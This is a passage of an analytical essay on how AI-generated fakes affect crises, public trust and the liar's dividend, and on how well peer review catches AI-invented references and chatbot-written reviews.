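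Seger's best evidence for the method is that earlier exercises anticipated communication failures during Covid-19 and events much like the Southport riots. *dinner parties and information ecosystems* (2026), from the newsletter distillations/constellations, mentions a 2018 scenario about a pandemic with rumours about its origin. These matches are impressive, but judging the method would also require a count of the scenarios that never happened. Seger adds that if the crash has not happened yet, that is because the right factors have not aligned, but one could say the same of almost any imagined disaster.

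Such exercises are better at showing where a response would get stuck. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, participants had no agreed threshold for declaring a national crisis, so they spent their time debating what they were facing instead of responding. That finding is useful even if the imagined crisis never happens, because the lost time lengthens the correction delay. The Demos group recommended work in seven areas, but only some of it could help within hours, such as digital signatures that prove where a video came from and agreed emergency procedures for social media platforms. Other work, such as rebuilding local newspapers, would take years.

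### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear war is the extreme case of an act that nobody can undo. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), leaders would traditionally have roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response. New hypersonic weapons, which can steer around sensors, could cut that to less than ten minutes.

A viral video should not be enough to start a war. Early-warning crews rely on satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch and on radars that track missiles in flight. A witness told a UK parliamentary committee that the radar station at Fylingdales, in northern England, monitors ballistic missile threats for the NATO system. American crews look for confirmation from both satellites and radar, because a single fault is unlikely to cause false readings in two different kinds of sensor. In November 1979, a training program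 made American warning computers display a massive Soviet attack, but officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing. Imitating an attack convincingly would require falsifying the sensor data, which a video generator cannot do.

Governments can often check a false report about their own forces by asking them. In September 2026, Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows American Carrier On Fire After Iranian Missile Attack* (2026) debunked an AI-generated video that had been online since at least March. Half a year is a long time for the public to wait for a correction, but the US Navy already knew whether one of its carriers was on fire.

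A fake could still make a leader more likely to believe a false alarm, even if it doesn't affect the warning sensors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an alarm is 1,000 times as likely during a real attack as at other times. If a leader thinks the chance of an attack today is one in a million, the alarm raises it to about one in a thousand, and a fault is still much more likely. But if fake videos of burning ships have already convinced the leader that the chance is one in a thousand, the same alarm raises it to about 50%.

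In an essay quoted in *Disinformation as a multiplier of existential threat* (Drollette, 2026), the security analyst Herbert Lin argues that AI could overload the staff who have to sort true reports from false ones and leave less time for decisions. AI Frontiers notes that leaders also tend to fix on the earliest ideas they hear, and that many of the most dangerous options in the Cuban Missile Crisis came up in the first days, before discussion ruled them out. A fake that lasts only a few hours could therefore influence which options leaders consider. Lin's three scenarios are hypothetical, but AI Frontiers reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images and spread them online.

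Keeping machines away from the launch decision would not remove this risk. According to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they intend to keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Human control protects against a faulty machine, but not against a fake that misleads the people in control.

Leaders may also use fakes that they do not believe. Drollette summarises an argument by Polina Sinovets that in October 2022 Vladimir Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to claim that Ukraine was about to set off a "dirty bomb", a conventional explosive that scatters radioactive material. On this account, he wanted to justify a possible Russian nuclear strike in advance and so frighten Ukraine and its allies. A correction could not change the mind of a leader who already knew the claim was false,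 though it could lead other governments to withdraw their support.

### A few people or millions

Slow, widespread misbelief does harm because many people hold it. A campaign may have to change many thousands of votes, and a measles outbreak requires many unvaccinated children. In a crisis, misleading a handful of people can be enough to cause harm. Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest depositors held $13.3 billion, equal to about a third of what customers withdrew on its last full day, and in several countries one person can order a nuclear launch.

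False beliefs that build slowly give a society more time to respond, and many of their effects are reversible, since voters can remove a government at the next election. But people may waste that time. A handbook from FBA, Sweden's agency for peace and security, argues that slow-burning crises are often more dangerous than sudden shocks, because the case for acting may not be compelling until few options remain.

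The defences also differ. Rebuttals and lessons in judging sources can reduce false beliefs over weeks or years, but they can't help a trader who has three minutes to act. In a crisis, making people wait or making their acts reversible helps more. An exchange can pause trading when prices fall sharply. A government can insure deposits, so that customers lose nothing by leaving their money in the bank (about 90% of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured). A military can require a second kind of sensor to confirm an attack. Missile submarines would survive a first strike, so a president can wait for the explosions before responding.

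These measures work even when nobody knows whether the claim is true, as is the case in a crisis, but they also delay the response to real emergencies. AI might reduce this drawback. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) suggests that AI in early-warning systems could greatly reduce the risk of accidental escalation if it gave leaders more time to decide.

### Why most of the fakes fizzled

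Most of these fakes did little damage because somebody with access to the facts quickly corrected them and the people who mattered believed the correction. AP staff disowned the tweet, a fire department reported that nothing had exploded, and railway staff inspected the bridge. When the American government made a false claim, reporters with military sources contradicted it, as Mediaite's *Trump Energy Secretary Deletes Post Claiming Navy Escorted Oil Tanker* recounts. The crisis view therefore depends partly on the correction view. If newsrooms and public agencies were weaker, corrections would take longer and the same fakes would do more harm.

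Defenders of the crisis view have two good replies. First, even an excellent institution can be too slow. AP took no more than ten minutes to respond, about as fast as an organisation of people can, but the market reacted in three. Second, a good record so far is weak evidence about rare disasters. If one in 20 crises like those that CETaS counted ended in catastrophe, there would still be a 46% chance of seeing none in 15 crises.

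But a quick denial helps only if people believe it. The fire department could stop the Pentagon rumour with a short post because almost nobody suspected it of covering up an explosion. Seger notes that only 43% of Britons consider their government trustworthy, so a similar post from the Treasury during a bank run might not stop many customers from withdrawing their money.

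## Whether believing too much or trusting too little does more harm

*Credulity* is accepting claims too readily, including false ones. *Generalised distrust* is doubting claims and sources across the board, including true ones. A customer in a bank run can make both mistakes at once by believing a false rumour and rejecting the Treasury's true denial. People who fear mass persuasion worry mostly about credulity, but those who fear that errors will go uncorrected have more reason to worry about distrust. A credulous person who believes an error may also believe the correction, while someone who distrusts everything will reject both.

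### Discernment and bias

*Discernment* is how much more readily people accept true claims than false ones, while *bias* is how readily they accept claims in general. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) describes two imaginary studies. In study A, participants accept 50% of true news and 20% of false news. In study B, they accept 80% of true news and 50% of false news. Discernment is 30 points in both, but participants in A wrongly reject half of the true news, while those in B wrongly believe half of the false news.

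To measure bias, Pfänder and Altay subtract the error rate for false news from the error rate for true news. Study A scores 50 − 20 = 30 points, a lean towards scepticism, and study B scores 20 − 50 = −30, a lean towards credulity. If a lesson on misinformation made B's participants respond like A's, belief in false news would fall from 50% to 20%, but errors on true news would rise from 20% to 50%. Participants would be no better at telling true news from false, though the lesson would look successful in a test that measured only belief in false news.

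### One hundred news items

*Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* (Acerbi, Altay and Mercier, 2022) compares interventions by simulating an overall information score, which rises when people accept reliable information and falls when they accept misinformation. Counting errors in an imaginary set of 100 news items takes the same approach.

Suppose 5 of the 100 items are false, and people accept 30% of the false items and 60% of the true ones. On average, they accept 1.5 false items (5 × 0.3) and reject 38 true ones (95 × 0.4), for a total of 39.5 errors. If they stopped believing any false items, they would still make 38 errors. If they instead became 10 percentage points less likely to accept each item, whether true or false, they would make 48.5.

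| | True items accepted | False items accepted | Errors if 5 items are false | Errors if 50 items are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 39.5 | 35 |
| No belief in false items | 60% | 0% | 38 | 20 |
| Ten points more distrust | 50% | 20% | 48.5 | 35 |
| Ten points more trust | 70% | 40% | 30.5 | 35 |
| Belief in everything | 100% | 100% | 5 | 50 |

When falsehoods are rare, distrust causes far more errors than it prevents. When half of the items are false, it causes as many as it prevents, so the total stays at 35. Acerbi and colleagues concluded that because misinformation is so rare, fighting it can do little to improve the overall quality of people's beliefs compared with raising trust in reliable sources.

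The last row calls for caution because it makes believing everything look like the best policy. The calculation assumes that the share of false items stays at 5%, but liars respond to their audience. If everybody believed everything, liars would have much more to gain, and that share would soon rise. The calculation is therefore a better guide to small changes in trust than to large ones.

It also treats all errors as equally bad. With 5 false items and 95 true ones, extra distrust does more good than harm only if believing a false item is more than 19 times as harmful as rejecting a true one (95 ÷ 5). This threshold falls to 4 with 20 false items in 100, and to 1 with 50. So if AI raises the share of falsehood in what people see, general caution becomes more worthwhile.

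A ratio of 19 is not absurd. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions* that misinformation can harm individuals and societies, for example through its effect on health behaviour. Believing the MMR rumour can leave a child unprotected, while doubting a true story about a football transfer does no harm. But a parent can also come to believe the rumour by rejecting the true report that the vaccine is safe, and on important subjects the two errors often lead to the same false belief.

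### A missile alert

Rejecting some true messages can do great harm. In an article for International Security Journal, Elizabeth Seger asks readers to imagine an emergency text message warning of a high risk of a nuclear strike on the nearest major city. The news has reported tension between nuclear powers for months, so the warning is plausible. But the recipient knows that social media is full of bots, and she first thinks the message could well be fake.

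If the alert is real and people accept it at the 60% rate used above, 400,000 residents of a city of a million would not take shelter. Believing a false alert does much less harm. In January 2018 Hawaii's emergency agency sent one by mistake and took 38 minutes to correct it. Residents were terrified, but nearly all of them were unharmed.

Distrust tends to do more harm when people need to act on a true warning to protect themselves, while believing too readily tends to do more harm when a false accusation could lead to an attack. The people who rioted after the Southport murders had believed a false claim about the killer, and a more doubtful public would have been safer. A population that becomes more trusting or more distrustful of everything will therefore respond better to one kind of message and worse to the other.

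### How people judge real headlines

Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries judged the accuracy of news. Participants rated true news 1.12 standard deviations above false news. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a true item is higher than a random rating of a false one about 79% of the time. Participants also leaned towards scepticism, by 0.32 standard deviations. Where the researchers had data on individuals, 59% of participants doubted true news more than they believed false news, and 35% did the reverse.

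People were about equally good at telling true news from false whether or not it suited their party, but they were much more sceptical of news that didn't.

These results fit the view that excessive doubt is the more common error, but they depend on which falsehoods people saw. The vast majority of the studies used claims that sites such as Snopes or PolitiFact had already debunked. Three papers, with 10,170 American participants, instead used automatically collected headlines and asked people about them shortly after publication. Those participants were worse at telling true from false and tended to err towards belief. Fluent AI-written falsehoods that nobody has yet checked are probably more like the fresh headlines than the debunked claims. Being asked to rate accuracy may also make people more careful, so they may be less discerning, and perhaps less sceptical, when they scroll through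 a feed.

Efforts to fight misinformation can add to the doubt. In experiments published in 2024, Emma Hoes and colleagues studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips for spotting misinformation and news coverage of the problem all reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. In an article from the University of Zurich, Hoes notes that reliable news is still much more common than misinformation in many Western democracies. In those countries, as in the 100-item example, a small loss of belief in true news can outweigh a larger loss of belief in false news.

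### Whether AI fakes lower trust in real news

Warnings about AI can have the same side effect. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed some of their 897 Canadian participants videos about using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. Those who watched became more likely to call online news false, but no better at telling which news was false. The videos didn't explain how to recognise a fake, so the result counts more against bare warnings, which are common in the news, than against practical lessons.

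A larger experiment had less gloomy results. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected German newspaper. In early 2025, 17,199 of its readers took one of two quizzes. One asked them to tell AI-generated pictures from real ones, and the other asked in which countries real pictures had been taken. Readers answered only 28% of the questions in the AI quiz correctly, compared with 88% in the other, so the AI quiz showed them how easily a fake could fool them.

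The AI quiz raised participants' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also lowered their trust in all the outlets and platforms they were asked about, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by an average of 0.05 standard deviations. Yet they visited the newspaper's site 2.5% more often than the other group over the next three days, and a slightly larger share of them still subscribed five months later.

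Campante and colleagues explain this with a model in which readers want accurate reports and AI makes every source noisier. A good newspaper can limit the added noise by checking its pictures, so it becomes less reliable than before but more reliable relative to other sources. A reader can then sensibly trust it less and use it more, so a drop in stated trust need not lead people to abandon good sources. But 94% of the participants already subscribed, and the control group rated their trust in the paper at 2.9 out of 3, whereas someone who trusts no newspaper has no similar source to turn to. The alarm also seems to have been brief, since a follow-up survey of 1,683 people in February 2026 found no lasting increase in concern.

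### The liar's dividend

Doubt also helps people who have something to hide. The *liar's dividend*, a term from the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, is the advantage a guilty person gains by calling real evidence fake once people know that fakes are common. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested it in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read or watched a real story about an offensive or embarrassing remark by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. Some then saw a made-up reply in which the politician called the story false. One version stressed that nobody can know what is true any more, and another blamed political opponents.

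Both replies to written stories raised support for the politician, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations on average, and even supporters of the other party softened towards the politician. In the first experiment, 44% of readers opposed a politician who did not reply, compared with 32% to 34% for one who claimed the story was fake. Lying also gained more support than apologising, though a fact-check could cancel the gain.

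The lie mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain, and only for the reply that blamed opponents. That test ran in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong and more people had heard of deepfakes than in the 2021 test. Schiff and colleagues cannot tell which of these mattered, or whether the difference came from using another survey company. The experiments also ended before anyone with a phone could make a convincing fake video, and "that's a deepfake" is a much more plausible excuse now.

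Schiff and colleagues expected the false claims to reduce trust in the media too, but found no such effect. Only 23% to 33% of the comparison groups said they trusted the media, so trust may have had little room to fall. The result suggests that a politician can benefit from distrust without noticeably adding to it, at least with a single lie. The two errors also overlap here, because a voter who believes the excuse trusts the report too little and the politician too much.

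Dismissing a real recording as fake does not always work. In July 2023, during Sudan's civil war, the politician Mubarak Ardol claimed in a post that an authentic leaked recording of him and two others was AI-generated. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, examined 105 of the most-liked comments on the post and found that 91% rejected his claim and 2% accepted it, though popular comments on one social network are a poor sample of Sudanese opinion. Many commenters pointed out that the recording contained inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought AI could not yet produce. That argument was reasonable in 2023, but it gets weaker as AI improves.

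Elsewhere, such claims have done more damage. In Gabon, Schiff and colleagues recount, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped set off an attempted coup. Seger adds that a similar claim helped clear a Malaysian cabinet minister. These cases show that distrust, like false belief, can do sudden harm.

### Whether recordings can still settle disputes

Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge a society loses when recordings become easy to fake. Regina Rini argued in a 2020 paper that recordings are an "epistemic backstop" for testimony, meaning they support our practice of taking one another's word. A recording can correct a false account, as the White House tapes did in Richard Nixon's case. People who know they may have been recorded are also more careful to tell the truth. If anyone can dismiss a recording as fake, both effects weaken, and testimony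 becomes less reliable even where no recording exists.

At about the same time, Don Fallis described the loss in terms of information. On his account, a video carries information about an event to the extent that seeing it should change our estimate of whether the event happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe, a 20% chance that a video of it will surface if she did, and a 0.1% chance that someone will fake one if she didn't. The video is then 200 times as likely if she is guilty, so seeing it should raise our estimate from 10% to about 96%. If easier faking raises the chance of a fake to 4%, the video is only five times as likely if she is guilty, and our estimate should rise to about 36%.

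The video gives viewers less information because fakes could exist, even if it is genuine and nobody has ever fallen for a fake. Some of the new doubt about recordings is therefore correct, since a viewer who remained 96% sure would be too credulous.

In 2023 Joshua Habgood-Coote replied that such fears overstate the role of technology. People have faked photographs for as long as they have taken them. In the 1860s William Mumler of Boston sold fake portraits that showed his customers with the ghosts of their relatives. Habgood-Coote argues that recordings have been reliable because of social practices, such as norms for making, editing and using them and penalties for breaking those norms. If those practices survive, or new ones replace them, deepfakes need not cause an "epistemic apocalypse".

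His reply can be expressed in Fallis's arithmetic. The 4% is the chance of a fake from sources in general. If the video comes from a newspaper that would publish a fake only 0.1% of the time, our estimate should still rise to 96%, however easy faking has become. The journalist Narain Batra writes in *Truth isn't the answer to 'fake news'* that a photograph used to count as evidence because somebody had to be there with a camera. On Habgood-Coote's view, that was never enough, and we always had to ask who took the photograph.

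This is persuasive about recordings from a known source, but many of the most valuable ones don't have one. After George Floyd died in 2020, the Minneapolis police described his death as a medical incident during an arrest. A teenager's phone video showed an officer kneeling on his neck. She had no newspaper behind her, and the misleading account had come from an official institution. If people believe only videos from established institutions, it becomes harder to correct those institutions. Technical labels could help somewhat, but Batra cites a review by NIST, the American standards agency, which concludes that watermarks and detection tools give useful signals but no guarantees. They often fail after a clip is cropped, compressed or reposted.

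Which philosopher is right depends partly on who has to vouch for a recording. Rini's worry is strongest when a stranger's video challenges an official account. Habgood-Coote has the better argument when footage comes from a newsroom with a reputation to lose, provided the newsroom still checks it.

### Warranted and unwarranted distrust

Distrust is an error only if the source deserves trust. If an agency makes 100 statements and 95 are true, someone who believes them all makes 5 errors, and someone who rejects them all makes 95. If the agency becomes less reliable and only 40 in 100 are true, the believer makes 60 errors and the sceptic 40.

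Some of today's distrust is warranted in this sense. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe which found that people's trust in particular news outlets correlates strongly with fact-checkers' ratings of them. They also think low trust in news on social media may be good, since that news may be less accurate on average than news on news sites. A doctor who doubted the Canadian paediatric journal's case reports would have been right, and if Doctorow is correct, a patient who distrusted the American drug regulator would have been right too.

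But people can reject a fake for reasons unrelated to whether it is fake. In March 2024 a British-Israeli broadcaster, Jonny Gould, posted a fake, AI-generated recording in which Sudan's army chief seemed to order attacks on civilians. Mohamed examined 106 popular comments on the post and found that 82% rejected it. Only about a tenth of the reasons these commenters gave had to do with AI. Far more often they attacked Gould, sometimes for being Jewish, or declared their support for the army. Some thought the recording was real and defended what the general appeared to say. Most of these people would presumably have rejected a genuine recording too, so their distrust did not depend on whether the recording was real.

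A useful test of distrust is whether it would fade if the source improved. Polls that ask people whether they trust the government or the press can't show this, because they group informed critics with cynics. Khan (2026), in *The fraying social contract and its implications for national preparedness*, finds that extremists and hostile states exploit Britain's weakening trust to make crises worse, and calls for sustained investment in public trust. The best way to make that investment depends on how much of the distrust is warranted.

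Knowing whom to distrust also depends on trusting someone else. Most people can't discover for themselves that a medical journal has printed fictional patients. They have to hear it from a magazine, another journal or a court, and believe it. Someone who distrusts everything would have doubted the Canadian journal's invented cases, but would have had no reason to doubt them more than any other medical report.

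## Whether science and peer review still catch errors

People who trust a medical journal rely on other scientists to check its papers for mistakes. Before publication, an editor sends each manuscript to referees, who usually work unpaid. After publication, other laboratories may repeat the experiment, which scientists call replication. If the result turns out to be wrong, the journal can correct or retract the paper. Scientists also choose which papers to cite and build on, so a weak result may drop out of use.

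Nearly all checking of scientific papers takes scarce human time. A careful referee needs hours, a replication can take a laboratory months, and a retraction often begins with one stubborn reader who keeps writing to the editor. AI has sped up writing papers much more than checking them. But it is hard to tell whether the checking has got worse, partly because it was never very good. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, reported sending out for review a paper in which they had put eight weaknesses. The 221 referees who replied found two each on average.

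### Invented references

A reference to a paper that doesn't exist is a small error, but it is unusually easy to count. In May 2026 *The Lancet* published a count by Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University, who used AI to audit about 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical research. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes the method. The software used each reference's identifier to fetch the official record and compared that record with the reference. If they didn't match, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched four databases for the cited paper. It counted the reference as fabricated only if the paper was in none of them.

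The team found 4,046 fabricated references, in 2,810 papers, among the 97.1 million it could check. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 it was one paper in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277. The fabricated references looked plausible, with correct formatting and the names of real researchers. In a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

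The system's precision was 91%, so about 9% of the references it called fabricated were not. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence, objects in Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the letter gives too little detail about how the team built and tested the system. False alarms are unlikely to explain the rise, though, since they would make the growth look smaller than it was if they occurred at a steady rate.

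Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured the share of 111 million references from PubMed Central and three preprint servers, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, whose titles matched no known work. A few real references also fail to match, because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the excess over the share before ChatGPT. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to December, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

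The two estimates are far apart. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample have about 51 references each, so 0.27% is about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's figure for the end of 2025 is 51 per 10,000 papers. Much of the gap probably arises because Topaz's team could check only references with a working identifier. A reader who commented on the Retraction Watch article suspected that the most blatant fakes were among the 23% they left out. Zhao and colleagues' estimate would also include references that have become harder to match since 2022 for other reasons. Even so, both teams found that the steepest rise began in mid-2024, which fits the time it takes to write and publish a paper with a chatbot's help.

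A paper's findings can still be sound if it contains an invented reference. In Topaz's data, 91% of the affected papers had only one or two invented references, and he thinks many were honest mistakes by authors who didn't check what an AI tool gave them. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the analysis "simplistic" because it doesn't separate references that support a paper's conclusions from incidental ones. Two former medical editors, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, would retract every paper with an invented reference to make authors more careful. Topaz prefers a correction if the reference is incidental. That seems fairer to readers as well, since a retraction would also withdraw the sound results.

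### What moderators and journals let through

Zhao and colleagues also checked whether moderators and journals catch these references. The manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references of those they accepted. But these moderators screen submissions without refereeing them, and 78.8% of the invented references got through. The team then traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. The top tenth of journals by prestige had clearly fewer invented references and the bottom tenth clearly more, with no consistent pattern in between.

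Reviewers at leading AI conferences also miss fabricated references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) examines 100 that the company GPTZero found in 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, though three to five reviewers had approved each paper. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, mention a more obvious failure, a peer-reviewed materials science article that opened with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic".

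Publishers have also been slow to respond. When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers. However, most of those papers probably dated from 2025 or later, and some were only weeks old.

Journals left most bad papers uncorrected even before chatbots. *Estimating scientific coherence using population-level indicators and research production data* cites estimates that between 1.5% and 5% of the world's scientific papers come from paper mills, companies that sell manufactured manuscripts. It also cites a study of 20.7 million papers in PubMed, of which journals had retracted 11,756, or 0.06%. Even if every retracted paper came from a mill and the lower estimate is right, journals had retracted only about 4% of the mills' output. The comparison is rough because the estimates cover different sets of papers, but it suggests that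 journals normally leave well over 90% of bad papers uncorrected.

Retraction counts are not much help either, because a rise could mean more fraud, better policing or both. According to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, retractions grew by 22% a year between 2000 and 2022 while publications grew by 6%, so the number of retractions per paper doubled about every five years.

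### Reviews written by chatbots

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference, publishes its peer reviews, so outsiders can test them for AI-generated text. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites an estimate by Pangram Labs, which makes detection software, that about 21% of the reviews for the 2026 conference were fully AI-generated.

*Sem-Detect* (2026) compares two AI detectors on the reviews of about 600 ICLR papers. Pangram's tool classed 24% as AI-generated and 32% as refined with AI, while the Sem-Detect tool classed 5% as AI-generated and 61% as refined. Both found signs of AI use in more than half of the reviews, but their estimates differ widely on how often AI generated the review rather than refining a person's work.

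Some independent evidence supports Pangram. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a search of 159,775 comments by ICLR authors found 58 accusations that a particular review was AI-generated. Pangram's software had flagged 50 of those reviews as fully AI-generated. But authors presumably complain about the obvious cases, which are also the easiest for software to detect. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) reports tests in which Pangram's software caught more than 90% of reviews that AI had written with little human input and never flagged a purely human one. It did flag some reviews that people had written and then polished with AI, so a conference that allows polishing can't safely punish referees based on its flags alone.

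Other detectors are worse. *Gen-Review* (2025) reports that one, Binoculars, flagged six ICLR reviews as AI-written even though they dated from 2019 to 2022, before chatbots were publicly available. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites a biomedical test in which detectors mistook 82.8% of AI-written reviews for human ones.

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote the reviews, but the harm depends on how many errors the reviews miss. Suppose that each human referee has a 25% chance of noticing a given error, as in the *BMJ* experiment, and that referees notice errors independently. The chance that at least one of three referees catches it is then 58%. If a chatbot with a 50% chance of noticing the error replaces one referee, that chance rises to 72%. But if all three referees paste the manuscript into the same chatbot and get the same answer, it falls to 50%, even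 though each referee is now twice as likely to catch the error.

If 21% of reviews are AI-written and these are spread at random, only about 1% of papers with three reviews would have all three written by AI. AI reviewing on that scale could help if chatbots are better at finding errors. The benefit would shrink as more referees used them, because their reports would miss the same errors. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* describes a "hivemind effect" at ICLR, in which AI-written reviews tend to raise similar weaknesses and questions. Authors can also use a chatbot to find and fix errors before they submit a manuscript, and a referee who uses the same chatbot will then add little.

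### The cap at arXiv

arXiv's moderators are volunteers, and their workload has grown quickly. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, then nearly doubled again in two. The September 2026 submissions also produced almost 9,000 support tickets, about two for every nine papers.

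On 1 October arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers a month, which it called a "stopgap" while it improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, blamed a fairly small group of authors who submit many poor papers. Gault (2026) quotes him as saying that good papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Submissions in October still reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

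The record doesn't prove that the cap failed. October has an extra day, and daily submissions rose by only about 1%, compared with an average of nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month is also too little to judge by. A per-author limit can't do much about growth in the number of authors, and AI makes it easier for newcomers to write papers.

The cap was arXiv's fourth new restriction in about a year. arXiv had already stopped taking most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and announced one-year bans for people who submit AI "slop". In the stock-and-flow model, an institution would use restrictions like these to try to keep its correction rate from falling as errors pile up. But they also make some careful authors wait and may shut out newcomers without contacts.

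### How a fake disease reached a journal

Bixonimania, the eye condition that Osmanovic Thunström's team invented, got past several people who could have stopped it. Chatbots picked it up within months from the team's fake preprints and blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström had not expected this, because she thinks of preprints as "academia's sort of tabloids" (quoted in Smithsonian magazine).

*‘Bixonimania’ Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India then cited the fake preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed Springer Nature journal. Osmanovic Thunström blames researchers who compile references with AI tools and don't check them, according to the newsletter aicentral. Neither the three researchers nor the referees seem to have opened the preprints, where they would have found thanks to a Professor Ross Geller, a character in the sitcom *Friends*.

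A reporter's questions led *Cureus* to retract its paper and the preprint server to take down both fakes. But the story of the hoax became distorted too. In May 2026, a widely shared thread claimed that ChatGPT had diagnosed 40 million people with bixonimania. The newsletter traces that number to OpenAI's unrelated estimate of how many health questions ChatGPT gets in a day.

An automated reference check would not have helped, because the preprints existed and had titles, authors and a date. A person or program had to read them to find the problem.

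### Where machines can check

Mathematics is the field best suited to automatic checking. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, in which every step has to follow from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A small program called a kernel then checks each step. Its accuracy doesn't drop over a long proof or depend on who wrote it.

Computers could check some proofs more thoroughly than human referees even before chatbots existed. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. A panel of 12 referees spent several years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not check everything. Hales and some 20 colleagues then wrote a formal version that computers could check, and the computers finished in 2014. AI can now do much of the work of writing formal proofs. As AI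 companies produce proofs of open problems, formal versions let mathematicians accept a result without trusting the company that produced it.

People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the theorem is supposed to mean. If someone defines a term wrongly, the kernel may accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem. But the statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so people can check many more results in the limited time they have.

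References are nearly as easy to check. Topaz's team wants publishers to run automatic checks before peer review, and Renee Hoch of PLOS told Retraction Watch that the publisher is exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. Such checks could remove most of the invented references, but Zhao and colleagues warn that as papers cite works that don't exist, those works start to appear as entries in Google Scholar, where a checker may take them for real. They add that a more common error is to cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't contain. Hosseini considers such citations the bigger problem and says researchers are far from being able to detect them.

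AI can also find some mistakes in the body of a paper. Federico Bianchi and colleagues (2025) had a language model search published AI papers for errors with a clear right answer, such as wrong formulas or miscalculated tables. Human experts confirmed 263 of the 316 possible errors they reviewed. The model found an average of 3.8 errors per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, most of them minor. This is one of the few comparisons of papers from before and after ChatGPT's release, but papers may also have become longer or more complicated, which could explain some of the increase.

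Claims about nature are much harder to check. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, surveyed more than 600 scientists. Respondents said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, but 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking AI's output. The scientists came from online panels, so the survey may include too many keen AI users, and Google sells the kind of tool it was studying.

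Codreanu contrasts a proof, which a computer can check against formal rules, with a predicted protein function, which somebody has to test in a living system. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), he adds that health and life scientists spend the largest share of their saved time on checking. Untested hypotheses are not errors, and having many good ones is useful, but testing them takes laboratories and staff that could otherwise repeat doubtful experiments. Journals and universities already tend to reward new findings more than replications.

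### More errors or weaker checking

The number of errors in published papers can rise because authors submit more of them or because referees miss a larger share. Nearly all of the increase in invented references comes from authors submitting more of them. According to CIDRAP, the rate of invented references in biomedical papers rose more than 12-fold between 2023 and 2025. If journals now miss about 85% of them, as the bioRxiv figures suggest, weaker checking alone could explain that rise only if journals used to miss about 7%. That is implausible, because referees have never routinely looked up references. Topaz and colleagues cite earlier reviews that found errors in about one in four references in medical journals.

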